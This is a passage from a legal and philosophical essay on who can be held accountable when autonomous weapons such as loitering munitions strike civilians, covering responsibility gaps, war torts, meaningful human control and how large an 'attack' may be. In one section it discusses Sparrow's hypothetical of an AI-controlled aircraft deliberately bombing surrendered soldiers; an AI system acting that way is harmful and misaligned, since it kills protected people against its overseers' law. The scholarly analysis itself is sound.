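Ohlin considers convicting the reckless commander only as an accomplice. But an accomplice has to assist somebody who committed the crime, and here that could only be the weapon. A court would therefore have to declare the machine a responsible agent to label its user's crime more fairly. This is the best example of the confusion that Roff and Moyes had in mind, though they do not mention it. Ohlin's alternative is a new, lesser offence of recklessly committing an international crime. He describes the change as modest but doubts that the ICC's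 member states would adopt it.

### Why the label is not enough

Even if a suitable offence exists, calling the weapon a tool does less to establish who is at fault than the briefing implies. In the earlier example, a commander sends a Harpy over an inhabited area for nine hours. If it destroys a radar beside a block of flats, the tool view implies that investigators should examine her conduct. She may reply that nobody could have known where the radar would be by the eighth hour. If she understood this when she launched the weapon, her reply is close to a confession of recklessness. But if her superiors had assured her that the weapon was safe to use there and the lawyers had approved it, she may have committed no crime, and any fault lies with officials like those Corn wants to prosecute.

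An anti-personnel mine is a tool by any account, but that does not mean there is always someone to prosecute when a farmer steps on one.

Roff and Moyes partly acknowledge this. They write that accountability becomes more straightforward once people accept a requirement for human control, because the people exerting control are then responsible. On that account, responsibility depends mostly on human control and very little on whether the weapon is called a tool. If nobody understood what the weapon was likely to hit, describing it differently does not change that. Philosophers also worry that in such cases no one can fairly be blamed, even morally.

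Control can also come too late to prevent the first unlawful strike. Ohlin quotes two lawyers, Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack, who think that an operator may escape liability because she lacked effective control over the weapon's behaviour. They add that the commander who called for the weapon will be on notice once it has seriously broken the law. That notice may protect people from a second unlawful strike.

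Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, distinguishes more usefully between systems that extend a person's will and systems that replace it. He argues that people can keep both control and responsibility if they use autonomous systems to extend their will. On this view, the Harpy might extend a commander's will on the half-hour mission at sea but largely replace her judgement on the nine-hour patrol.

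The fourth step of the briefing's argument holds up better against these objections than the rest. It concerns what people may delegate before an attack and does not depend on finding someone to punish afterwards. Peter Asaro, whom Spadaro quotes, explains why delegating to a machine differs from delegating to a soldier. A commander can pass an obligation to another responsible person, whose conduct she must then oversee. A weapon cannot take on an obligation, so the obligation stays with her. She therefore cannot meet it by pointing out that the machine was good at judging, though this does not establish how closely she must judge each strike, which is what the two sides of the treaty debate disagree about.

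### Digital subordinates

Some recent writers favour the direction that Roff and Moyes warned against. *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, a 2025 post on the blog Justice in Conflict, argues that traditional forms of liability, such as ordering, aiding and abetting, and command responsibility, "must now evolve" because international criminal law developed around human agents. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, go further and ask courts to recognise "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, decision-support systems that the Israeli military used to recommend targets in Gaza.

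Their first proposal would make a commander answer for an AI system under her control much as she answers for her troops. It would also expand the category of commander to include developers, procurement officers, operators and others who made decisions along the way. The second would hold people responsible for knowingly relying on AI in ways that make unlawful outcomes more likely. Scharf and Bazzy prefer this to strict liability and think courts can do it by adapting existing doctrines, without new treaty rules.

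The proposal could bring into court people whom a narrow reading of command responsibility would miss, including the officials Corn was concerned about. It also doesn't have to involve a strange theory of mind. Courts treat companies as persons for many purposes without supposing that they have feelings, and "digital subordinate" could be a legal fiction of the same kind.

But Spadaro's objection still applies to this fiction, because a subordinate must have committed a crime and software cannot form the intention to commit one. Ohlin's point about accomplices applies too, since accessory liability normally requires a guilty principal. The conduct that Scharf and Bazzy describe under the second heading is also blameworthy without treating the software as a partner. A court could find that a person who knowingly relies on a system in a way that makes unlawful strikes more likely has taken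 a risk with other people's lives.

Scharf and Bazzy also warn, in the same article, that people tend to anthropomorphise AI, which encourages trust and an illusion of control. It would be unfortunate if courts reinforced this habit by calling the software a subordinate. Filler suggests a simpler remedy: keeping an audit trail. The records give investigators evidence for holding a commander to account, and they do not excuse her.

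## Whether anyone is answerable when the weapon errs

Suppose an army buys a loitering munition built to destroy troop carriers. The manufacturer's programmers trained its image-recognition software on a large set of pictures and then fixed it, so it does not keep learning in flight. In trials the software mistook about one civilian vehicle in a thousand for a troop carrier. The manual gives this figure, and the army's lawyers approved the weapon for use away from towns. A commander hears from good sources that an enemy unit will come down a rural road and that the villagers have left. She limits the search to one hour and a few kilometres of road, and an operator launches the munition, which nobody can call back. A bus with mud over its windows comes along, carrying the last of the villagers. The software classes it as a troop carrier, and the munition destroys it.

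Calling the munition a tool directs investigators to the people who made, bought and used it, but the launch was lawful, and they may not find anyone to hold answerable. *Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that treating an autonomous weapon like any other weapon in an operator's hands "does not change the analysis", because the operator is unlikely to have foreseen the civilian deaths. Roff was one of the report's two outside reviewers, a year before she and Moyes recommended treating the weapons as tools.

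The bus case raises three problems, and solving one may not solve the others. A criminal court may have nobody to convict, the relatives may have nobody they can fairly blame, and the state that sent the munition may owe them nothing. Lawyers call it an accountability gap when a weapon causes unlawful harm and the law cannot hold anyone liable in proportion to that harm. The moral counterpart is a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed.

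### Whom a criminal court could convict

The programmer knew how often the software erred in trials, but he knew nothing about this road. He chose the training pictures and decided how closely a target had to match them. A prosecutor would investigate him if he had falsified the trial results, but he reported them honestly. The operator knew the search area and her orders. She controlled when the weapon was launched but not what it did afterward, and she would be at fault only if she had made an error such as entering the wrong coordinates. The commander knew the error rate and what her intelligence staff had told her. She decided whether to use the munition, where, and for how long.

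Human Rights Watch argues that the person who launched the munition would be directly responsible only if she intended to commit a crime, and it applies the same test to programmers and manufacturers. If none of them meant to kill civilians, a case against them would normally fail. Even if someone did, the operator and the programmers could each blame the other's instructions.

That test may be too strict, since some courts would accept recklessness, but the outcome in the bus case would be the same. A commander is not reckless if she sends a weapon with a low, known error rate to a road she has good reason to think is clear of civilians. Nor is she liable under command responsibility, because the munition has committed no crime for which she could answer as its superior.

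Human Rights Watch contrasts this with a crime by a human soldier, whom a court can convict even if his commander knew nothing. The contrast is fair for deliberate killings but misleading here. If a gunner had looked at the muddy bus through his sights, honestly mistaken it for a troop carrier and fired, he would not have intended to attack civilians, and a court would probably acquit him too. So autonomy did not create the gap in criminal responsibility in this case. Autonomy matters more when a gunner would have recognised the target as civilian. A gunner who saw children at the windows and still fired would be guilty, but if a munition whose sensors cannot recognise a child destroyed the same bus, there would be no equivalent defendant.

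It is also unclear whether the strike was unlawful. The bus was a civilian object, but an attacker who took all feasible precautions and made a reasonable mistake may not have broken humanitarian law. If so, the case falls outside the accountability gap as lawyers define it.

The first bus would put the commander on notice, but Human Rights Watch asks how much she would have to learn from it. An error by one weapon might put her on notice about that weapon only, or about every weapon with the same programming. The second seems right, because copies of a program share its faults. It is harder to say whether one kind of error, such as mistaking a civilian for a soldier, should also put her on notice that the weapon may misjudge proportionality. Judges who know little about software may accept that the next mistake was unforeseeable.

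### Whom the relatives could sue

Civil courts can award compensation for negligence, and sometimes even when no one was at fault, so the relatives might do better there. Human Rights Watch examines this option mainly under American law, reasoning that victims who cannot win in a country so favorable to lawsuits are unlikely to win elsewhere.

The manufacturer knew the error rate and disclosed it, and it controlled the design, though within the army's requirements. American courts protect a military contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor did not hide a danger it knew about. If the army specified this munition in detail, the manufacturer meets all three conditions. A separate rule shields contractors from claims that arise out of combat.

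Even without those immunities, the relatives would have to show that the munition was defective. A court may infer a manufacturing defect from the failure itself, as when a car's brakes stop working. Human Rights Watch doubts that civilian deaths would support the same inference, because humanitarian law tolerates some incidental harm to civilians. That argument does not quite fit this case, because the bus was the target. The manufacturer could argue more convincingly that this was one of the roughly one-in-a-thousand errors predicted in the manual.

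The relatives could also attack the design by arguing that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. In 2015 Human Rights Watch expected that plaintiffs would find few similar products to compare. That is less true now, since manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as letting an operator authorise the strike and call it off. The relatives' lawyer could fairly ask why this weapon had no link to an operator who could do the same. But the immunity rules would probably end the case before any court considered that question.

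The army would be at least as well protected. The US government has given up some of its immunity from civil suits, but it remains immune for policy choices, combat activities and claims arising abroad. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner. A US court held that the passengers' heirs could sue neither the government nor the manufacturer of the air-defence weapon. The ship's crew had decided to fire, so this part of the gap is older than autonomous weapons, and describing such weapons as tools or agents would not help close it.

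### What the state owes

What happened to the bus is easier to attribute to the state under international law than in the state's own courts. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, the conduct of a state's organs, including its armed forces, is the conduct of the state. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine carried out the act. They say autonomy complicates only the responsibility of individuals.

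That makes the destruction of the bus the state's act, but the state is responsible only if the act also broke an obligation. The government can repeat the commander's defence that she took every feasible precaution and made a reasonable mistake. If that defence succeeds, the state owes nothing, even though it admits that it destroyed the bus.

Rebecca Crootof proposes "war torts" to address this problem. Industrial accidents helped push courts to develop modern tort law, which compensates people for injuries that often involve no crime. Crootof would similarly make states liable for serious violations of humanitarian law involving autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault. As Nayak and colleagues summarise her argument, state responsibility is needed because no individual acts with the required intent.

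War torts would address the state-level gap but not the other two. The relatives would get compensation, and the defence ministry would have a reason to prefer munitions that make fewer mistakes. But the proposal would help the relatives only if the destruction of a civilian bus counts as a violation in itself. If they must also show that the attack broke the rules on precautions, the commander's carefulness remains a defence, and they would again have to prove fault.

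Human Rights Watch criticises a similar idea, a no-fault fund like the one that compensates Americans injured by vaccines. It doubts that many governments would agree to one, or that these weapons have the social value that justifies such schemes. It also argues that compensation is not accountability, which involves deterrence, moral blame and recognition that someone has wronged the victim. It is right about blame but seems to overstate the point about deterrence, since a state that has to pay for every bus its weapons hit has some reason to avoid hitting them, although a rich state may treat the payments as a running cost.

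Nayak and colleagues drafted treaty language for autonomous cyber weapons that would cover the strike on the bus if states extended it to munitions. A state would be responsible for harm that a system causes within the limits of its authorised deployment, whether or not a person was involved in the targeting decision. To avoid responsibility, the state would have to show both that people had sufficient control at deployment and that the harm came from an action outside the system's programmed limits. The munition stayed on the right road, struck within the hour, and hit what its software classed as the right kind of target, so the state would be responsible.

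States might not pay in practice. Nayak and colleagues examine eleven cyber operations that investigators have attributed to states, and find strong technical attribution but almost no legal consequences or compensation. They put the damage from one of them, the 2017 NotPetya attack, at about 10 billion dollars.

### Matthias and Sparrow on blame

Compensation would not settle for the relatives whose fault the deaths were. Andreas Matthias, a researcher at the University of Kassel, named this problem in his 2004 article *The responsibility gap*. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be able to choose freely between alternatives. With ordinary machines, the manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because she can learn from it what the machine will do. For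 a candle, common knowledge serves as the manual. A man who burns his house down while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

Machines that keep learning while in use disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, records how difficult each stretch was, and steers by comparing new ground with old. It drives into a hole. Its operator gave no command that caused the fall. The programmer can reply that his method was sound and that the vehicle relied on data it gathered after landing. If the software is a neural network, nobody can look up the mistaken entry, because the network stores what it has learned across many numerical weights. In systems that learn by trial and error, mistakes are also part of learning. Matthias concludes that there is a growing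 class of machine actions over which nobody has enough control to take responsibility. He does not think giving up such machines is realistic.

Much of this does not apply to the munition, whose software stopped changing before it left the factory. Engineers could test it, and the manual included their findings. By Matthias's own reasoning, the commander accepted responsibility for the stated error rate when she used the weapon as described. But she could not know from that rate which vehicle an error would involve, so she had much less control than the owner of a candle.

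Matthias also allows that some losses are nobody's fault. A technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm and with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, is not to blame if it falls into a hole. Society bears the loss. Nobody finds this disturbing, presumably because the accident hurts no one, whereas a weapon's error can kill civilians.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, argues in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires that somebody can be justly held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, killing enemies when no one will answer for it treats them like vermin, and their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen, but he objects to any weapon that typically leaves nobody responsible.

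In his example, an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmer is not to blame if he warned buyers that the machine might attack the wrong targets. Nor is he to blame if the machine has learned from experience and makes choices that he could neither predict nor control, any more than parents are for what their children do after leaving home.
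- The commander's orders determine less and less of what the machine does as it becomes more autonomous. If it really chooses its own targets, blaming her for the result is unfair.
- The machine is a suitable object of blame only if people can punish it, which requires that it suffer in a way that moves us as human suffering does. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would no longer spare anybody.

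Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who are too independent for their officers to control fully but not mature enough to take the blame. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and credits Sparrow with its fullest version.

Some writers cite Sparrow in discussions of mistaken strikes, but he stipulates that his example involves no targeting error. He also writes that existing fire-and-forget weapons raise no ethical questions beyond those of other long-range weapons. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow thinks this comparison may be close enough if a weapon's autonomy means only that it is sometimes unpredictable, in which case the commander would be responsible for the bus.

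Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if the machine really makes choices, and calling the munition a tool denies that it does. If the label is accurate, it therefore removes the gap. A more ordinary problem remains, because several careful people can together cause a terrible accident.

### Whether the commander can be blamed after all

Michael Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects Sparrow's argument and holds that autonomous weapons are not wrong in principle. Robillard treats the weapon as the product of human decisions, so its apparent choices are really those of the people who built and programmed it. This seems right about the munition. But the decisions behind the bus deaths include a choice of training pictures, a figure in a manual, a lawyer's approval and an intelligence report. Each may have been reasonable, so tracing the deaths to human decisions does not guarantee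 that any of those decisions was blameworthy.

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich challenges the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. He argues that a superior can be morally responsible because she is in command. The commander in the example could have kept the munition in its box or chosen another road, and the villagers would have lived. This is a good answer to Sparrow, whose case against blaming commanders rests on their lack of control. It is less helpful with the bus, because the commander lacked knowledge more than control and had no particular reason to think she needed to prevent any deaths.

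Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, attack the comparison with child soldiers. They think Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and the adults who helped him are clearly responsible for killings by the children the group abducted in and around Uganda. Giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, like handing a learner the car keys and staying at home. A machine's near-competence therefore does not excuse the people who deploy it. This argument works well for weapons that nobody should have trusted, but the army had tested this munition and had some grounds for trusting it.

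In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in war. They suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept that responsibility in advance, by signing what they call a "blank check". A general who signed one for an autonomous weapon would at least give the relatives of civilians it killed a named person who owes them an explanation. His consent also weakens Sparrow's objection that it is unfair to blame an officer for what she could not control. The gap in criminal responsibility would remain, because accepting responsibility in advance does not mean the general intended to kill civilians.

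### Deaths for which nobody is to blame

Simpson and Müller think that a different gap does exist, and that it is sometimes acceptable. Their first example is a bridge. A public authority decides how reliable it must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers obey the weight limit. If it collapses because an engineer put too much sand in the concrete, or because someone drove a seven-ton truck over a bridge meant for five, the engineer or the driver is to blame. But a flood expected once in 300 years may destroy a bridge that was built and used properly. Making the bridge strong enough to survive would have used money that could do more good elsewhere, so nobody is to blame for any deaths.

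They apply the same scheme to weapons. Governments would set a reliability standard, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to use the weapons only in the conditions it covers. Anyone who failed to do their part would be to blame for the resulting deaths. If everyone did their part, nobody would be to blame for the errors the standard allowed, such as one civilian attacked for every hundred combatants.

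A single strike can't show whether a weapon meets such a standard. Simpson and Müller compare the weapon with an anti-malaria drug that makes a few patients hallucinate. One such case doesn't prove that the drug is worse than it should be, because that depends on how many others have taken it and how they fared. The relatives would need the record of all the munition's engagements, which probably only the army has. Simpson and Müller add that the drug company may owe a patient compensation even if it did nothing wrong in selling the drug. Their view therefore fits well with war torts.

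One objection is that the villagers never agreed to carry this risk and gain nothing from it, while the army that uses the munition keeps its own soldiers safe. Simpson and Müller answer with an example in which 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 chance of death, so 40 are expected to die. One policy would cut the deaths to 11 but put a million of these people in greater danger than before, which is objectionable because they would be worse off for the benefit of others. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for the rest. Everybody would be safer, though some would benefit more than others. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons could be like the second policy.

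They set two conditions. The weapons must put enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and that risk must be as low as technologically feasible. They admit that it is a deep and difficult question whether the first condition is likely to be met. Their comparison also assumes that the amount of fighting stays the same. If cheap munitions lead an army to attack more often, civilians might face more danger overall even if each attack is safer than before.

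The second condition, that the risk was as low as it could have been, is stricter than it looks. If a link to an operator would have worked on that road and saved the bus, the risk could have been lower, and those who chose a munition without such a link are to blame after all. That finding is more useful than anything the relatives could learn by asking whether the munition is an agent.

### Tracking and tracing

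An army could design its systems so that somebody is always answerable, instead of looking for a culprit afterwards. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) develop this idea in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, using a theory of free will by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, summarise the theory as holding that we are responsible for an action if it came from a mechanism that is our own and responds to reasons. The theory doesn't require a person to make each movement directly, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can argue that highly autonomous systems may still be under human control.

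"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" proposes two necessary conditions for such control. The first, tracking, is that the system must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The second, tracing, is that it must always be possible to trace the outcome back to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who is in a position to understand what the system can do and to accept moral responsibility for it.

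The people behind the munition had a reason to spare civilians, but its software did not respond to the fact that only civilians were on the bus. A single failure does not show that the weapon was unable to track such facts, just as a good driver who once misses a red light has not lost the ability to see them. Whether the weapon had that ability depends on why the software failed. If its sensors could normally tell a bus from a troop carrier but the mud prevented it, the munition may meet the condition in general despite failing on this occasion. If the sensors cannot tell the two vehicles apart in any weather, it never met the condition.

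Tracing depends on what the commander understood. In the original example, she had read the manual, knew the error rate, chose the road and expected to answer for the result, so the outcome can be traced to her. Suppose instead that the manual had said only "highly reliable", and that the programmers knew the software did badly with dirty vehicles but didn't know which road she would choose. She would have chosen it unaware of the fault. Several people would have contributed to the strike, but none would have been in a position to understand it. The munition would therefore fail the tracing condition, and this could be discovered before anyone launched it.

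Meeting both conditions would not make the commander criminally liable. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that some civil liability requires only a fairly simple causal link, whereas criminal law usually demands knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. They warn that if governments hold somebody responsible who lacked the matching kind of control, the result may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. Their account therefore addresses the moral gap, and only if people apply it before a strike. Applying it after the bus has been hit can show that nobody was in a position to answer for the strike, but it cannot put anyone in that position.

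The tracking condition also needs some interpretation. In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in the account so that designers can use it more easily. As the bus suggests, any version of the account has to settle what happens when the people in charge have bad reasons. A munition that faithfully carried out a commander's wish to terrorise villagers would respond to her reasons very well. The word "moral" in the condition seems meant to exclude this, but then someone has to decide which reasons count, and the commander may not be the right person to do so.

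Liu and Xu found in 2025 that meaningful human control still had no universally accepted definition, and they describe it as closer to a philosophy of control than to a theory that people can act on. They report that Robbins (2024) analysed the phrase word by word and took "meaningful" to refer to whatever enables people to regulate a machine and accept moral responsibility for it. This makes responsibility part of the definition of control, but an army would still need to know which arrangements provide such control.

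Nayak and colleagues score a system from 0 to 1 on how well the state can understand, predict, override and later audit it, and on whether the state has time to step in. They give override the largest weight, 0.30, but say the weights are illustrative. They use understanding and prediction to measure tracking, which is questionable. Tracking concerns whether the machine responds to reasons. Understanding the machine is something people do, so it seems to belong with tracing.

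The score also lets strength in one respect make up for weakness in another, a problem already raised by Article 36's review questions. A munition that nobody can recall gets zero for override, but with full marks elsewhere it would score 0.70. Under the paper's formula, that is enough to pass even when the target most likely to be civilian has a 60 per cent chance of being so. A commander may not attack something that is probably a civilian bus, however well she understands her weapon. Nayak and colleagues recognise the general problem and require a separate check on each of the five ratings as well as the total, so the munition would fail because of its override rating.

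## Whether control must cover each attack or the whole targeting process

To judge whether an attack is lawful, people have to know where it begins and ends. This is easy for a single rifle shot but harder for a munition that searches a region for hours and may strike several vehicles, because one officer could count the whole flight as one attack while another counted each strike separately. In April 2016 Article 36 asked the British government to support meaningful human control over "every individual attack", and to explain what autonomous weapons imply for the concept of an individual attack. But if the whole flight is one attack, a single decision at launch could satisfy the request for control.

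### How large an attack can be

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in ...". Soldiers who fire from a trench they are defending are therefore attacking in the legal sense. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied this definition in its 2005 judgment against Pavle Strugar, in a passage that Case Matrix Network reproduces. The definition specifies what kind of act counts as an attack but sets no limit on area, duration or the number of targets.

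Lawyers also disagree about which kinds of act count as attacks. In the Lieber Institute's *The Definition of an “Attack” under the Law of Armed Conflict*, Christof Heyns and two colleagues argue that looting a hospital's equipment can be an attack under the rules that protect medical facilities, even if nobody uses violence. They keep the Article 49 definition for the conduct of hostilities, the part of the law that governs targeting.

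Article 57, which Queguiner quotes in an ICRC journal, sets a general duty for all military operations and more specific duties for attacks. In military operations, which include any manoeuvre with a view to combat, commanders must take "constant care" to spare civilians. According to an ICRC outline, those who plan or decide upon an attack must verify the target, choose weapons and methods that avoid or minimise civilian losses, and refrain from attacking if those losses would be disproportionate. Attackers must also cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the law prohibits it. People have to make these judgements less often if an army counts more of its activity as a single attack.

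Roff and Moyes accept that one attack can include several uses of force against several objects. They leave partly open how close together the objects must be and how long the attack may last. There is little doubt that twenty shells fired at one gun position are one attack. But an autonomous weapon may strike objects many kilometres apart that are connected only by fitting the same target profile.

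Other parts of the law give some guidance, but it conflicts. Article 51 of the same treaty forbids a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives as one, but only where civilians are concentrated, such as in a town. Britain, however, declared when it ratified the treaty that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the attack as a whole, not of isolated parts. That reasoning makes it easier for a government to count a long patrol as one attack. Gaudreau counted nearly 150 declarations about this treaty, from 34 states.

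### Why Roff and Moyes put control at the tactical level

Military planners distinguish the strategic level, where governments and senior commanders set the aims of a war, from the operational level of campaigns and the tactical level of particular engagements. Roff and Moyes say that humans must control attacks at the lowest level where someone has to make a legal judgement, which they take to be the tactical level.

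Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to take precautions. Roff and Moyes infer from this that commanders have a duty to keep control over attacks, and that the treaty's drafters meant people to use their own judgement about each one. A general therefore cannot show that she controlled a strike by pointing to her orders for the campaign. A weapon also may not go from one attack to the next unless a person makes a new legal judgement and orders it to.

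Roff and Moyes also argue that, without a requirement for human control, an army whose weapon can search a province for a week has a reason to call the week's fighting one attack. The commander would then make her legal judgement once, at the start, with information that covered very little of what followed. She might honestly claim to have obeyed the law, because it requires a judgement for each attack and she made one. Roff and Moyes conclude that requiring autonomous weapons to comply with existing law is not enough while armies can stretch the law's key terms. They want the requirement for human control to prevent armies from stretching the meaning of "attack".

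This reasoning is circular. People must have control over each attack, but the need for control is also supposed to limit how large an attack can be. A government that counts an eight-hour search as one attack can accept the ban on moving from one attack to the next without changing anything it does.

The circularity is not a problem if Roff and Moyes mean that an attack may be no larger than a person can properly judge with the information she has. The rule's purpose then limits what counts as an attack. But the permitted size will vary from place to place, and somebody must decide what "properly" requires.

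### What Article 57 supports

The American law professor Eric Talbot Jensen rejects the inference. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he goes through Article 57 clause by clause and finds no requirement that a human judge each target. He reads the article as requiring an analysis, which a machine might one day carry out as well as a person or better. He thinks the goal should be the "best application possible" of the law's rules, whoever or whatever applies them. He quotes Paul Ney, the US Defense Department's general counsel, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful way to follow the law but should not be an end in itself.

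Roff and Moyes have good grounds for saying that people owe the duties. Jensen relies on the same point to argue that autonomous weapons create no accountability gap. He says that "those who plan or decide" includes commanders at every level, and he extends responsibility to the people who develop, review and approve weapons. But if these people owe the duty to verify a target, a machine's analysis can only be their means of performing it, so they need some reason to believe that it will work for the attack they are ordering. Jensen accepts much of this, since he says that states may not use a weapon that cannot apply the precautions.

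Jensen also quotes a difficulty for his own view raised by the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian. Terms such as proportionality may be deliberately vague, to leave room for context and expert judgement. If so, the precisely labelled examples that a learning system needs can hardly exist. Jensen grants that machines currently lack humanlike judgement but replies that no rule requires it.

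The inference about the tactical level is weaker. The words "plan or decide" do not specify a rank, and Jensen's account of the drafting shows that this was controversial. Switzerland complained that the phrase could burden junior soldiers with their superiors' responsibilities, and said it would read the obligations as applying only to high commands. Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden made similar statements. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, a very large majority of delegations nevertheless wanted a single provision for all situations, including close combat, in which quite junior officers may have to make very serious decisions.

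This history supports neither those who want to keep the duty at headquarters nor Roff and Moyes's claim that an operational or strategic commander can never have the necessary control. For example, a general might personally approve a strike on one enemy command post after studying that morning's photographs of it. She has then decided upon an attack, and she may know more about it than the crew who carry it out.

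A better reason to favor the tactical level, given by Roff and Moyes, is that people there usually know more about the particular place and time. On that view, rank is only a rough guide to whether the person deciding knows enough.

The duty to cancel an attack also favours a decision close to the time of the attack. IIHL (2021), in remarks from a round table on precautions at the Sanremo humanitarian law institute, describes precautions as a continuous obligation that usually lasts until the attack and sometimes into it. Jensen says that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on information it gathers or receives, but he does not require a human to make that decision. He accepts that nobody can cancel a missile or shell after launch.

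### An illustrative calculation

Some invented figures show why the size of an attack matters so much. A weapon is hunting for enemy vehicles. Civilian vehicles that resemble them appear at a steady rate, *r*, of 0.5 per square kilometre per hour, and the weapon wrongly engages a proportion, *p*, of 1 per cent of those it encounters. If it searches an area of *A* square kilometres for *t* hours, then:

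- expected encounters = *r* × *A* × *t*
- expected wrongful strikes, *m* = *r* × *A* × *t* × *p*
- chance of at least one wrongful strike = 1 − e^(−*m*)

The last formula comes from the Poisson distribution, which describes how often independent events happen when their average rate is known, and e is about 2.718. "Wrongful" here means only that the weapon hit a civilian vehicle by mistake; a court might still find the attack lawful.

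| Search | Similar vehicles per km² per hour | Area and duration | Expected encounters | Expected wrongful strikes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small rural | 0.5 | 4 km², half an hour | 1 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Large rural | 0.5 | 100 km², 8 hours | 400 | 4 | 98% |
| Town | 100 | 4 km², half an hour | 200 | 2 | 86% |
| Remote desert | 0.001 | 100 km², 8 hours | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.8% |

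The weapon has the same error rate in every row. Its commander can reasonably expect no mistakes on the small rural search, but should expect about four on the large one. To make the large search as safe as the small one, engineers would have to reduce the error rate from one in 100 to one in 40,000.

How she counts attacks also affects what she has to justify. If the large search is one attack, she judges it once and may try to weigh four wrongly destroyed vehicles against the value of everything the weapon destroys in eight hours. If each strike is an attack, she has to justify each one, and she cannot do that at launch because she does not know where the strikes will be.

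Limits on area and duration, such as those the ICRC proposes for a treaty, are not enough to protect civilians, as the examples of the town and the desert show. Even a brief search of a small area is dangerous in the town, while a long search of a large area may be fairly safe in the desert, where hardly anyone drives. Much of the protection therefore comes from the ICRC's further condition that no civilians be present.

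The formula assumes that the weapon can strike repeatedly, but a Harpy destroys itself in its first strike. If a single-use munition made the large search with no real target around, the 98 per cent would be the chance that its only strike hits a civilian vehicle. The formula also leaves out how many people are in each vehicle, what the army gains, and whether a supervisor could step in. The value of *r* is itself an estimate, and a commander will know less about the traffic across 100 square kilometres this evening than about the traffic on one road this morning.

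The most serious omission is the possibility that mistakes are not independent. Suppose the weapon's software fails only when vehicles are muddy, which happens on one day in ten, and that the weapon then wrongly engages 10 per cent of them. The average error rate is still 1 per cent, and the large search still produces four wrongful strikes on average. But it would produce about 40 on a muddy day and none on any other. A commander who relied on the average would be badly misled on a muddy day, but one who checked the conditions first might not be.

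### How many people decide on an air strike

The strongest opposition to requiring control over each attack comes from the study of how armed forces choose targets. Merel Ekelhof's *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019) argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe what people do in targeting. For her doctoral research at VU University Amsterdam, commissioned by the Dutch defence and foreign ministries, Ekelhof attended targeting courses and exercises and spoke with more than 50 practitioners, including pilots, intelligence officers and legal advisers.

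Her main example appears in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a guest post on its law blog. The pilot of an F-16 fighter has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Before take-off, the pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, the points to aim at, an estimate of the harm to civilians and the recommended weapons. Others, including lawyers and the commander, have already checked and approved the target.

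The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the compound. The aircraft's computer holds the coordinates and suggests the best moment for release, and the pilot presses a switch. Satellite signals guide the bomb the rest of the way. Because of the cloud, the pilot will probably never see the compound or anything near it. If the risk to civilians is low, the pilot may not have to ask for permission to release the bomb. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or assesses whether the strike is lawful.

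The pilot's role looks uncomfortably like that of a person who presses a button when a computer prompts them. Ekelhof sees arguments both ways. Pressing the switch is hardly the informed judgement that advocates of control want, but the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target and may have received enough information to be confident that the strike is lawful. She thinks it may be better to ask whether the military organisation as a whole, rather than the pilot, has meaningful control over its important targeting decisions.

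In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) traces those decisions through NATO's six-phase targeting process. Before the process starts, the alliance's governing council decides to intervene and approves broad sets of targets. The commander of the whole force then turns the political aims into military tasks. In the next phase, staff analyse, vet, validate, nominate and prioritise possible targets. Specialists then match a weapon to each target. Target selection, which the debate on autonomous weapons treats as a function of the weapon, thus begins before anyone has chosen a weapon. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence staff do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of targeting work.

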